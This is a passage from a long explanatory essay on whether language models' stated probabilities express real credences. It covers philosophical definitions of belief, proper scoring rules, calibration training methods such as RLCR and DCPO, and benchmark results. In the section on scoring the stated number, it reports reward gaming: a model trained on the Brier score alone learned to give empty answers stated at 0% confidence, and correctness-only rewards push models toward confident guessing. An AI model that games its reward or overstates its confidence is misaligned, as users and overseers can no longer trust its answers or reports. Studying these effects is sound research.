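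The repair removes a distortion but, as Keeling and Street acknowledge, it doesn't explain why the share of runs giving an answer should match a credence. In some cases the two clearly shouldn't match. A model asked to name any film that Fincher directed might answer *Fight Club* in 40% of runs, *Seven* in 35% and *Zodiac* in 25%. All three answers are correct, and the spread doesn't indicate doubt about any of them.

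### Defining a credence from token probabilities

Token probabilities avoid the lottery, but they attach to the wrong kind of thing. A credence concerns a whole proposition, such as that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and a token is too short to express one. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, try to connect the two through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They take a proposition p, put the question "Is it the case that p?" to the model, and look at how likely it is to agree. The assent probability, as(p), is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more". The dissent probability, ds(p), is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. The model's credence is then

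cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.56 to forms of "yes", 0.14 to forms of "no", and 0.30 to replies that avoid the question. The credence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14), or 0.80. Dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" keeps the evasive replies from making the model look less confident than it is.

Keeling and Street considered and rejected the same formula. Its supporters count "yes" and "no" because these express attitudes to the proposition, but "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" express attitudes too. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of the token "Yes" with a 12% probability of the token "probably" into one credence.

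Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies that comment on the model's own certainty. A model should write "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and nobody could check whether it does so if that phrase had already counted towards the credence. A stated probability is also a comment on the model's certainty, so their definition gives an unusually clear test of one. A stated 70% is true if cr(p) is 0.7, so it is false in the example, where cr(p) is 0.80. But leaving out hedged replies can give odd results. If a network gives "Probably" a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.09 and "No" 0.01, the formula yields a credence of 0.90 from "Yes" and "No" alone, even though the model hedges in nine replies out of ten.

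Rewording is a more serious difficulty. "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" are about the same proposition, yet models can give "Yes" a different probability after each. Hofweber and colleagues get a single number by fixing one form of question, but Keeling and Street would call that choice arbitrary. The definition also lets a model have a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation. Hofweber and colleagues reasonably treat this as a failure of rationality, since people have incoherent beliefs too. It is harder to accept that a model has two credences in one proposition because someone worded the question in two ways.

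The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it fails for a model that lies. It also assumes that the model has beliefs, and they doubt that every model does. Someone who believes they are head chef at a French restaurant is mistaken if they aren't, but someone who only imagines it makes no mistake. Truth is the standard for belief, but the standard for the internal states of a network trained only on text is how well they help to predict that text. Even a false picture of the world would meet this standard if it improved the predictions. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a network generally has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Further training that rewards truthful answers could make truth the standard for those states, though Hofweber and colleagues concede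 that human raters can reward only what they take to be true. On this account, a stated 70% from a text-only network would not correspond to any credence, while the same figure from a chatbot trained for truthfulness could be a true report.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares language models to humans. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth partly as a by-product. Herrmann and Levinstein use this against the claim that a system which only predicts text can't know anything. The comparison also seems to count against the previous argument, which ties the standard for belief closely to the process that shaped the believer. By that reasoning, a false human belief that helped its owner to reproduce would not be defective.

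### Four criteria for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein propose searching a network's activations for an internal representation of truth, meaning a pattern that marks a sentence as true or false, or as more or less likely, and that the network uses to produce its output. They don't rely on bets because a model can't collect on one, and money might not affect its choices if it could. Researchers can, however, read and alter every activation, and rerun the network with no memory of the last attempt. Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for calling a pattern belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

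The pattern should be accurate where the model ought to have true beliefs, since otherwise it couldn't help explain the model's success. Researchers can check this only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners or easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein showed that this can be misleading. When they added sentences containing "not" to one set of common facts, a probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

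Coherence requires a model's values for related claims to be consistent. A model that gives a claim a high value should give its denial a low one, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same value. Degrees of belief should come close to obeying the rules of probability, and researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the values for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough to identify belief, because a pattern that tracked what is true in some fictional world would also be coherent.

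The criterion of uniformity requires the same pattern to work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers. Researchers could then read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic, acknowledging that it is more a convenience for researchers than a feature of belief. A model could track the truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

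The criterion of use matters most for stated probabilities. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and researchers alter the pattern so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the pattern. The test is usually less straightforward, because a model that tries to help and one that tries to deceive both do better with true beliefs but write different things. Researchers therefore need some idea of what the model is doing before they can tell whether it is using a belief.

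On this approach, a stated 70% is true if the representation gives the answer a value of 0.7. But a representation could meet all four criteria and still have no effect on the stated figure. The network might use it to choose the name "Fincher" and then write "70%" for unrelated reasons. If the value happened to be 0.7, the figure would be true by luck. To test whether the representation affects the figure, researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the figure changed. They would also need to justify the scale, because a probe's 0.7 depends partly on how they trained the probe.

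### Beliefs as the best account of behaviour

Interpretationists don't require any such representation. As *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains, Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational in light of them. This behaviour includes what the system says. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to ChatGPT in 2025. In a comment on pauldfr's Substack newsletter, Goldstein argues that whether beliefs exist depends entirely on whether the best theory of behaviour includes them, just as the existence of tectonic plates depends on whether the best geological theory does. He insists that these are real beliefs, even if the system has no structured internal representation.

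The newsletter's author replied that geologists infer that plates exist and have causal powers, not just that the earth behaves as if it had plates. Interpretationists and people who look for beliefs in the activations disagree mainly about whether beliefs must likewise be separate causes inside the system. If they must, predicting the system's behaviour well doesn't establish that it has any, but if it is enough for beliefs to be indispensable to the best theory, searching the network for them is useful but optional.

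For an interpretationist, a stated 70% is true if the best account of everything the model does assigns the model a credence of 0.7. The stated figure is one piece of evidence among many. Suppose a model states a 70% probability that a drug dose is correct but repeatedly advises against checking the dose, even when an error would be dangerous and a check would be easy. If a credence of 0.95 predicts all this better, the stated 70% is false. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests a version of this idea by inferring one belief from many of a model's responses. The view also limits how exact a credence can be. If 0.65 and 0.75 predict a model's behaviour equally well, the model has no credence more precise than that range to report.

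In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers uses the interpretationists' definition of belief to define quasi-belief instead. A system has a quasi-belief that Fincher directed *Fight Club* if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. A quasi-belief may or may not be a real belief. By extension, a model that states 70% correctly reports a quasi-credence if its behaviour fits a degree of belief of 0.7, though the figure might still be false as a report of real belief. Chalmers expects some critics to say that models behave too inconsistently to have even quasi-beliefs. He replies that models need only a consistent core, and may have no quasi-beliefs outside it. A model might therefore have a quasi-credence about film directors but none about an obscure legal question on which its answers change with every rewording.

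Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. Even if so, many practical questions can be answered before then. Someone deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how the model's stated probability relates to its other behaviour and to the facts, and a quasi-credence is enough for that. Saying that models have quasi-beliefs is misleading if readers take it to mean that models have no real beliefs, because Chalmers's definition does not support that claim.

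### The model, the conversation or the character

A credence also needs a holder. Congdon lists the candidates that Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance of the model spread over several machines, and the thread of processing that makes up one conversation. Chalmers chooses the thread. Goldstein likewise treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, and thinks it is a mistake to look for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether such states belong to instances, threads or something else.

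Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the believer is the character that emerges in conversation between the user and the model. They are responding to Jonathan Birch, who held that the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion because one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, with only the text of the conversation connecting them. Keeling and Street reply that the character was never located in any one machine. If two copies of a model would continue the conversation in the same way, switching between them does not change the character. They compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in the novel *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn.

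Keeling and Street's argument assumes interpretationism and depends on denying that there is a second mind behind the character. When Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen in Dungeons and Dragons, nobody needs to suppose that the Queen has a mind, because Roberta's beliefs and intentions explain everything the Queen does. A model might seem to be in Roberta's position. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) compares a network trained only on text to an author, who has to work out what each character in a story believes. An author can write a confident detective without sharing the detective's confidence. Keeling and Street reply that, unlike Roberta, the network has no coherent psychology of its own apart from its usual assistant character, so the character is the only candidate for a mind.

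Whether a stated figure is a true report can depend on which of these positions is right. Suppose a user asks a model to play a detective who is convinced that the butler did it, and the detective says "95%". If the credence belongs to the character, the figure may be a true report, at least where the role is detailed enough to have a psychology. Keeling and Street doubt that a bare instruction such as "You are a pirate" creates one. If the credence belongs to the weights, the numbers fixed by training and shared by every conversation, the figure is probably a false report, because the same weights would give a different figure in the voice of a sceptical judge. A figure could report a credence of the weights only if it stayed much the same whichever character the model was playing.

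The choice also affects how to read sampling agreement. If each conversation is a separate agent, 100 fresh conversations are more like polling 100 people than reading one person's mind 100 times. The 40 agents that answer "Fincher" might all be sure, and so might the 35 that answer "Coppola". One could reply that the spread of answers describes what the conversations' shared starting point might lead to, since they are identical until the program draws the first word. But that starting point is only a prompt and a set of weights, and Keeling and Street hold that a character that no conversation has yet brought out is merely a potential mind.

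If an hour of discussion gradually moves a model's figure from 70% to 90%, then on Keeling and Street's account one character may have changed its mind. If the user instead enters a prompt that abruptly replaces the assistant with a quite different character, the two figures may report the credences of two believers, and both reports could be true. When a new conversation opens with "Who directed *Fight Club*, and how sure are you?", no character existed beforehand to hold a credence. The weights already existed and disposed the model to answer in certain ways, but on the character view, any credence reported by an answer of 70% must have formed after the question arrived.

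## What do scoring rules and training make the number mean?

A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 can still write 90%. A scoring rule grades a stated probability once the outcome is known, and a good one gives this forecaster a worse expected score for writing 90% than for writing 70%. Developers can also build a scoring rule into training, so that the model's stated probabilities shift toward ones that score well. The meaning of a model's stated probability therefore depends partly on whether training scored the probability itself, the answer that came with it, or only the text.

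### Why an honest report scores best

Glenn Brier published the best-known scoring rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. Let q be the stated probability, and let a be 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. The Brier score is the squared gap between them. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both are losses here, so lower is better:

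Brier score = (a − q)²

Logarithmic score = −ln q if the claim is true, −ln(1 − q) if it is false

Suppose the forecaster's credence is p. The forecaster expects a loss of (1 − q)² with probability p and a loss of q² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term contains no q, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so stating the true credence gives the lowest expected loss. That makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is proper too. For a credence of 0.7, the numbers are as follows.

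| Stated probability | Brier score if true | Brier score if false | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If the loss were the absolute difference between q and a, without squaring, the same forecaster would expect a loss of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. That is lowest at q = 1, so anyone with a credence above one half would minimize their expected loss by claiming to be certain.

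### What the proof assumes

The proof takes the forecaster's credence, p, as given and shows which number to report. It doesn't show that the forecaster has a credence, or had one before the question was asked. In training, a frequency can take the place of the credence. If a network can't tell ten questions apart and answers seven of them correctly, the same algebra shows that 70% is the single figure with the lowest average Brier score. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) state their version of the theorem with p as the true probability that the model's answer is correct. They add in a footnote that once the model has answered, this probability is really 0 or 1, though a predictor with limited information or computing power may still be uncertain.

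The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score. Nobody scores most of a chatbot's replies, so its stated probabilities depend on habits from training, which may have rewarded other things too. Suppose human raters like confident answers, and this adds 0.2q to a reward otherwise equal to the Brier score. The expected reward is then highest at q = p + 0.1, so a model with a credence of 0.7 maximizes it by writing 80%.

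Finally, the forecast must not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, and most later work makes it too. The assumption fails if a model's forecast that a bank will collapse leads savers to withdraw their money. Suppose the bank has a 20% chance of failing if the model publishes a forecast of 0%, an 80% chance if it publishes 100%, and a chance that rises evenly in between. Only a forecast of 50% would be accurate once published, and its expected Brier score is 0.25. Publishing 0% or 100% gives a better (lower) expected score of 0.20, even though both forecasts are off by 20 percentage points.

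*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast that stays accurate after publication a fixed point. It proves that the report with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, it shows how to design rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as desired, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) makes the related point that proper rules can reward an expert for using a prediction to manipulate the world. In the bank example, publishing 100% scores as well as publishing 0%, but makes the collapse four times as likely.

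Answer confidence raises a similar problem even when nobody reads the figure, because the model also chooses the answer whose correctness determines the score. A model that gives an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right, and states 70% confidence, has an expected Brier score of 0.21. It can get a perfect score of 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

### Good scores without beliefs

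Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and always states 60%. It is perfectly calibrated but uninformative, and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A second model has the same overall accuracy but states 90% on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and it answers correctly at those rates. It scores 0.09 on the first half and 0.21 on the second, for a better average of 0.15. The Brier score therefore rewards discrimination as well as calibration, since the second model's figures carry information about which answers are likely to be correct.

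Even so, that information doesn't have to come from a belief. If the first half were film questions and the second half legal questions, a rule that output 90% after the word "film" and 30% after the word "law" would also score 0.15.

Damani and colleagues found a real case of the constant figure. One of their models stated between 85% and 100% on almost every question. It answered about 91% of CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, correctly, so its expected calibration error and Brier score were both only 0.09. Another of their models had a calibration error of 0.30 and a Brier score of 0.17 on the same questions, although its figures separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.50. The first model's good score came from the choice of questions. On SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts, it kept its high figures but got only 12% of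 the answers right, and its calibration error was 0.88.

Imitating a well-calibrated person would also earn a good score. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) thought GPT-3 was unlikely to be doing this because its abilities were so different from a human's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse than them at arithmetic such as 2 × 3 × 7, so copying a person's confidence about arithmetic would have given the wrong probabilities.

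"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" tested this by training GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy across types of question was 21%. The model was then tested on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. Its stated confidence on these questions had a Brier score of 0.22 (lower is better), against 0.34 for the constant figure that had scored best in training. This is evidence against both imitation and a habit of stating the same figure. On multiplication and division, however, the model scored 0.155 and the constant scored 0.153, which gives no sign that the stated figures carried more information than the constant did.

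The training data also affected the probabilities GPT-3 stated. Each target was the model's average accuracy on similar questions, so a correct answer to 10 × 10 could get a low target if most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model. The results suggested that GPT-3 would write a figure such as 96% only if that exact figure had appeared in training.

### What each stage of training scores

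*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) explains how successive stages of training give a model different tasks. Its example is a coin that favours heads, assumed here to land heads 60% of the time.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss is the logarithmic score of each prediction, so it does best when its probabilities match how often each token comes next in the training text. But how often people write about something can differ from how often it happens. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. A network's probability for "heads" after "the coin landed on" likewise depends on how people write about coins.

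When a training text contains the words "I'm 90% sure", the loss depends on the probability that the network gave to "90" and not on whether the writer turned out to be right. Pretraining thus applies a proper scoring rule to the network's prediction of which figure a writer will use. A network that predicts these figures well is an imitator of the kind Lin and colleagues described, and its own figures will be about as well calibrated as those of the people it imitates.

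In multiple-choice questions, where the next token is the letter of an answer, the probability a model gives that token is closer to a probability that the answer is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities over text. It also reprints a chart of GPT-4's token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, which were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model calibrated in this way can still make false statements. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

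Developers then train the model to respond well to requests, using examples of good replies and rewards for individual outputs. If a user asks the model to predict the toss, it should always say "heads", which is right 60% of the time. Saying "heads" in only 60% of runs would be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training for accuracy therefore pushes the token probability of "heads" towards 1, while the coin's chance of landing heads stays at 60%. Researchers often call this gap overconfidence, which Wagner and Abend consider a category error because the two numbers were never supposed to agree. Sampling agreement has the same problem, since a model that says "heads" in all of 100 runs may have learned only that heads is the better guess.

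Asking for the probability of heads gives the model another task, which Wagner and Abend call second-order prediction. The best answer is now "60%", so exaggerating would make the model less accurate. Wagner and Abend argue that asking for the probability is the theoretically sound way to get event probabilities from a language model, unless developers train a separate estimator. They accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but attribute this to a weakness in the models' knowledge or reasoning, which further training could correct.

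That is a good argument for asking the question, but it doesn't show that a model's training rewarded good answers to it. Wagner and Abend's analysis assumes an agent whose beliefs already include a probability of heads, which is the first assumption of the properness proof. If training never compared a model's stated probabilities with outcomes, the model may write what a person would write.

### When training rewards only the answer

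Much of the training of reasoning models, which write out their working before answering, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. This reward doesn't depend on any stated probability, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model follows it with "5%" or "100%". Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, and it didn't state any confidence during training. They obtained its figures afterwards by adding an unfinished sentence about its confidence to its output and letting the model complete it. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, almost all the figures were between 90% and 100%, and the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

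Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with the same kind of reward and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so the figures became less informative about which answers were correct. Its calibration error improved from 0.435 to 0.372, but the paper notes that this error can shrink merely because accuracy rises. Here accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, which closed part of the gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

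Rewarding only correct answers also encourages guessing. If "I don't know" scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on one benchmark, SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

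Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it does better to say "I don't know" and score 0. Asking at several thresholds would show roughly where the model stops answering, which resembles finding Nora's credence from her betting prices and doesn't require the model to write a probability.

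Some tests now penalise errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions scored from −100 to 100. A model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0. In 2026 results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led with 44.

Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance does not by itself teach it to state good probabilities. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. Its stated confidence on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.31, only slightly lower than the 0.37 of the model trained on correctness alone. They explain that such a reward teaches the model only to judge whether its chance of being right is above or below one half.

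### Scoring the stated number

Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds the Brier score to the reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 70% chance of being correct gets 0.49 on average, one with a 30% chance gets 0.09, and deliberate nonsense stated with 0% confidence gets 0, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be correct.

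Both parts of the reward, the point for a correct answer and the Brier score, are necessary. When Damani and colleagues rewarded the whole output with the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score can cause the same collapse, because the expected penalty for stating an honest confidence can exceed the expected reward for being right. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, given with 30% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, whereas a nonsense answer with 0% confidence gets 0. In a toy task of guessing the next draw from an unknown distribution, a model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, while one trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right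 34% of the time. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic version didn't collapse but did slightly worse than the Brier version.

For the main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing the relevant paragraphs from some so that the model often lacked the information it needed. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence figure. They compared it with a model trained only for correctness, both alone and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether its answers were right.

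| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the type of question it was trained on, with little loss of accuracy. In mathematics the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar questions the error remained large, though it was less than half the error after training for correctness alone. The reward reduced the error more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, RLCR's error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

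When asked who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, for example, the model trained for correctness named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model named a Dr. David W. Schiedek with 25%. Both answers were wrong (the winner was Annick Bricaud), so the lower confidence was much better. The RLCR model's preceding analysis is less reassuring, because it asserts that the Society's website doesn't name the winner when the model had just written that it would need to look there.

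Ma and colleagues argue that the two rewards interfere when combined. Correct answers tend to come with higher confidence, so a training step towards correct answers also tends to raise confidence. If the model is already overconfident, the calibration reward pushes confidence down. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), applies one reward to the reasoning and answer tokens and another to the confidence tokens. On the five sets of mathematics problems, DCPO reached an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, while RLCR reached 56.5% and 0.139. Most of the advantage was in accuracy. Damani and colleagues had found that RLCR lost almost no accuracy in their own mathematics experiment (72.7% against 72.9%), so how much the rewards interfere may depend on the model and the training problems.

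DCPO's confidence reward penalizes the absolute difference between the stated probability and a target, instead of using the Brier score. The model answers each question eight times, and the target for each answer combines the share of the eight that were correct with whether that particular answer was correct. Suppose the model gets a question right 70% of the time and the two parts have equal weight. The target is then 85% after a correct answer and 35% after a wrong one. If the model can't tell which of its answers are correct, it minimizes the average penalty by stating 85%, not 70%. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training leads to the right probability under a strictly proper scoring rule, but their reward isn't one, so the case for DCPO depends on its results. The more recent *RL-ARC* (2026) returns to the Brier score and also uses the confidence the model states about its reasoning.

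### Revealing a belief or building an assignment

RLCR might train a model to report a degree of confidence it already had, or to produce a number that matches how often it has been right, and the reward is the same in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that a model already has information about how likely its answers are to be right before it is trained to state probabilities. Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated after seeing 50 examples in its prompt as after training on about 10,000. Fifty examples are too few to teach a model which sums it tends to get wrong, but they might be enough to teach it to express information it already had.

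Damani and colleagues' classifier weakens the case that a model's good confidence figures are readings of its inner state. The classifier is a second network that reads the question and the first model's written solution but has no access to the first model's activations. Yet on HotpotQA its figures separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as RLCR's did. A separate network can evidently learn to predict a model's mistakes, so the model's own good figures could come from the same kind of learning. On unfamiliar questions RLCR had a clearer lead, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. Damani and colleagues suggest that using one network for both the answer and the confidence figure may help, because the figure can draw on the representations that produced the answer. They also offer other explanations, including the effect of reasoning about uncertainty.

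Such training could also teach a model to measure its own success rate without revealing any belief. If a model gets a question right in about six of every eight attempts, that rate is a fact about the model before anyone asks for its confidence. A stated 75% that depended on the rate would be a measurement of it, even if the model had no credence about whether this particular answer was right.

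## How well do stated probabilities match what turns out to be true?

Researchers have checked language models' stated probabilities against the facts since 2022. The best models now do much better than those of 2023, but the results still vary with how hard the questions are and how researchers ask for and score the probabilities.

### From the first studies to current models

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) gave an early reason for optimism. In one of its methods, P(True), researchers show a model its own answer and take the token probability of "True" as the model's confidence (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025, *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*).

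In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Katherine Tian and colleagues tested the probabilities that chatbots state in writing. Many chatbots did not let outsiders see token probabilities, so the researchers instead measured how often a chatbot gave the same answer across ten runs. In chatbots trained on human preferences, stated probabilities were often better calibrated than this rate of agreement. Later papers often cite the result as evidence that stated probabilities are better calibrated than token probabilities.

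Miao Xiong and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). Most of the probabilities the models stated were multiples of five between 80% and 100%. For GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, the average expected calibration error was above 0.377.

Three years later, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Some were puzzles about moving objects or calculations, and others asked for a particular word in a well-known book. A quarter of the 200 questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% has an expected Brier score (lower is better) of 0.1875 (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview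 both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

Part of a good Brier score comes from knowing the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual score was clearly better, so its stated probabilities helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Nearly all its probabilities were close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and many of its confident answers were wrong.

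On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% but picked the right option much more often than that. They may have stated 25% because this type of question calls for "I'm guessing", rather than because it reflected their actual chance of success.

### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, so the average overconfidence depends heavily on which questions are included. The researchers also dropped every question that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86.

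The LifeEval test varies difficulty while keeping the subject the same. A model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so researchers can compare it directly with the stated one.

When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%. The stated probability rose by 46 percentage points, while the actual probability rose by 82. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. Any confidence figure that responds only partly to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, so the pattern doesn't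 require vanity or a wish to please.

| LifeEval results | Average stated probability | Average actual probability | Calibration error | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

Michael and colleagues also calculated how quickly each model's overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A value of 0 means that stated confidence falls in step with the chance of success, and 1 means that it doesn't fall at all. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a value of 0.05. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, had a value of 0.996, so its stated confidence barely fell as the questions got harder. The reasoning models' good results may not carry over to other subjects, because life tables are public and the models may have seen them in training.

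### Round numbers and stuck numbers

On LifeEval, 91.4% of the probabilities that chat models stated were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. If a model used all whole percentages equally often, the share would be about 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share was 18%, so it showed no sign of rounding, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 98.8%. People also round their probabilities, and the models' rounding seems to come from habits of writing, since fewer than 1% of the token probabilities that the researchers checked were multiples of 5%.

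Rounding does little harm in itself. Moving a figure to the nearest multiple of five changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points, which adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score of a calibrated forecaster. Claude Sonnet 4 rounded almost everything and still had a calibration error of only 0.063. A rounded probability is coarse, but it can still be a measurement. Writing the same figure almost every time is much more damaging.

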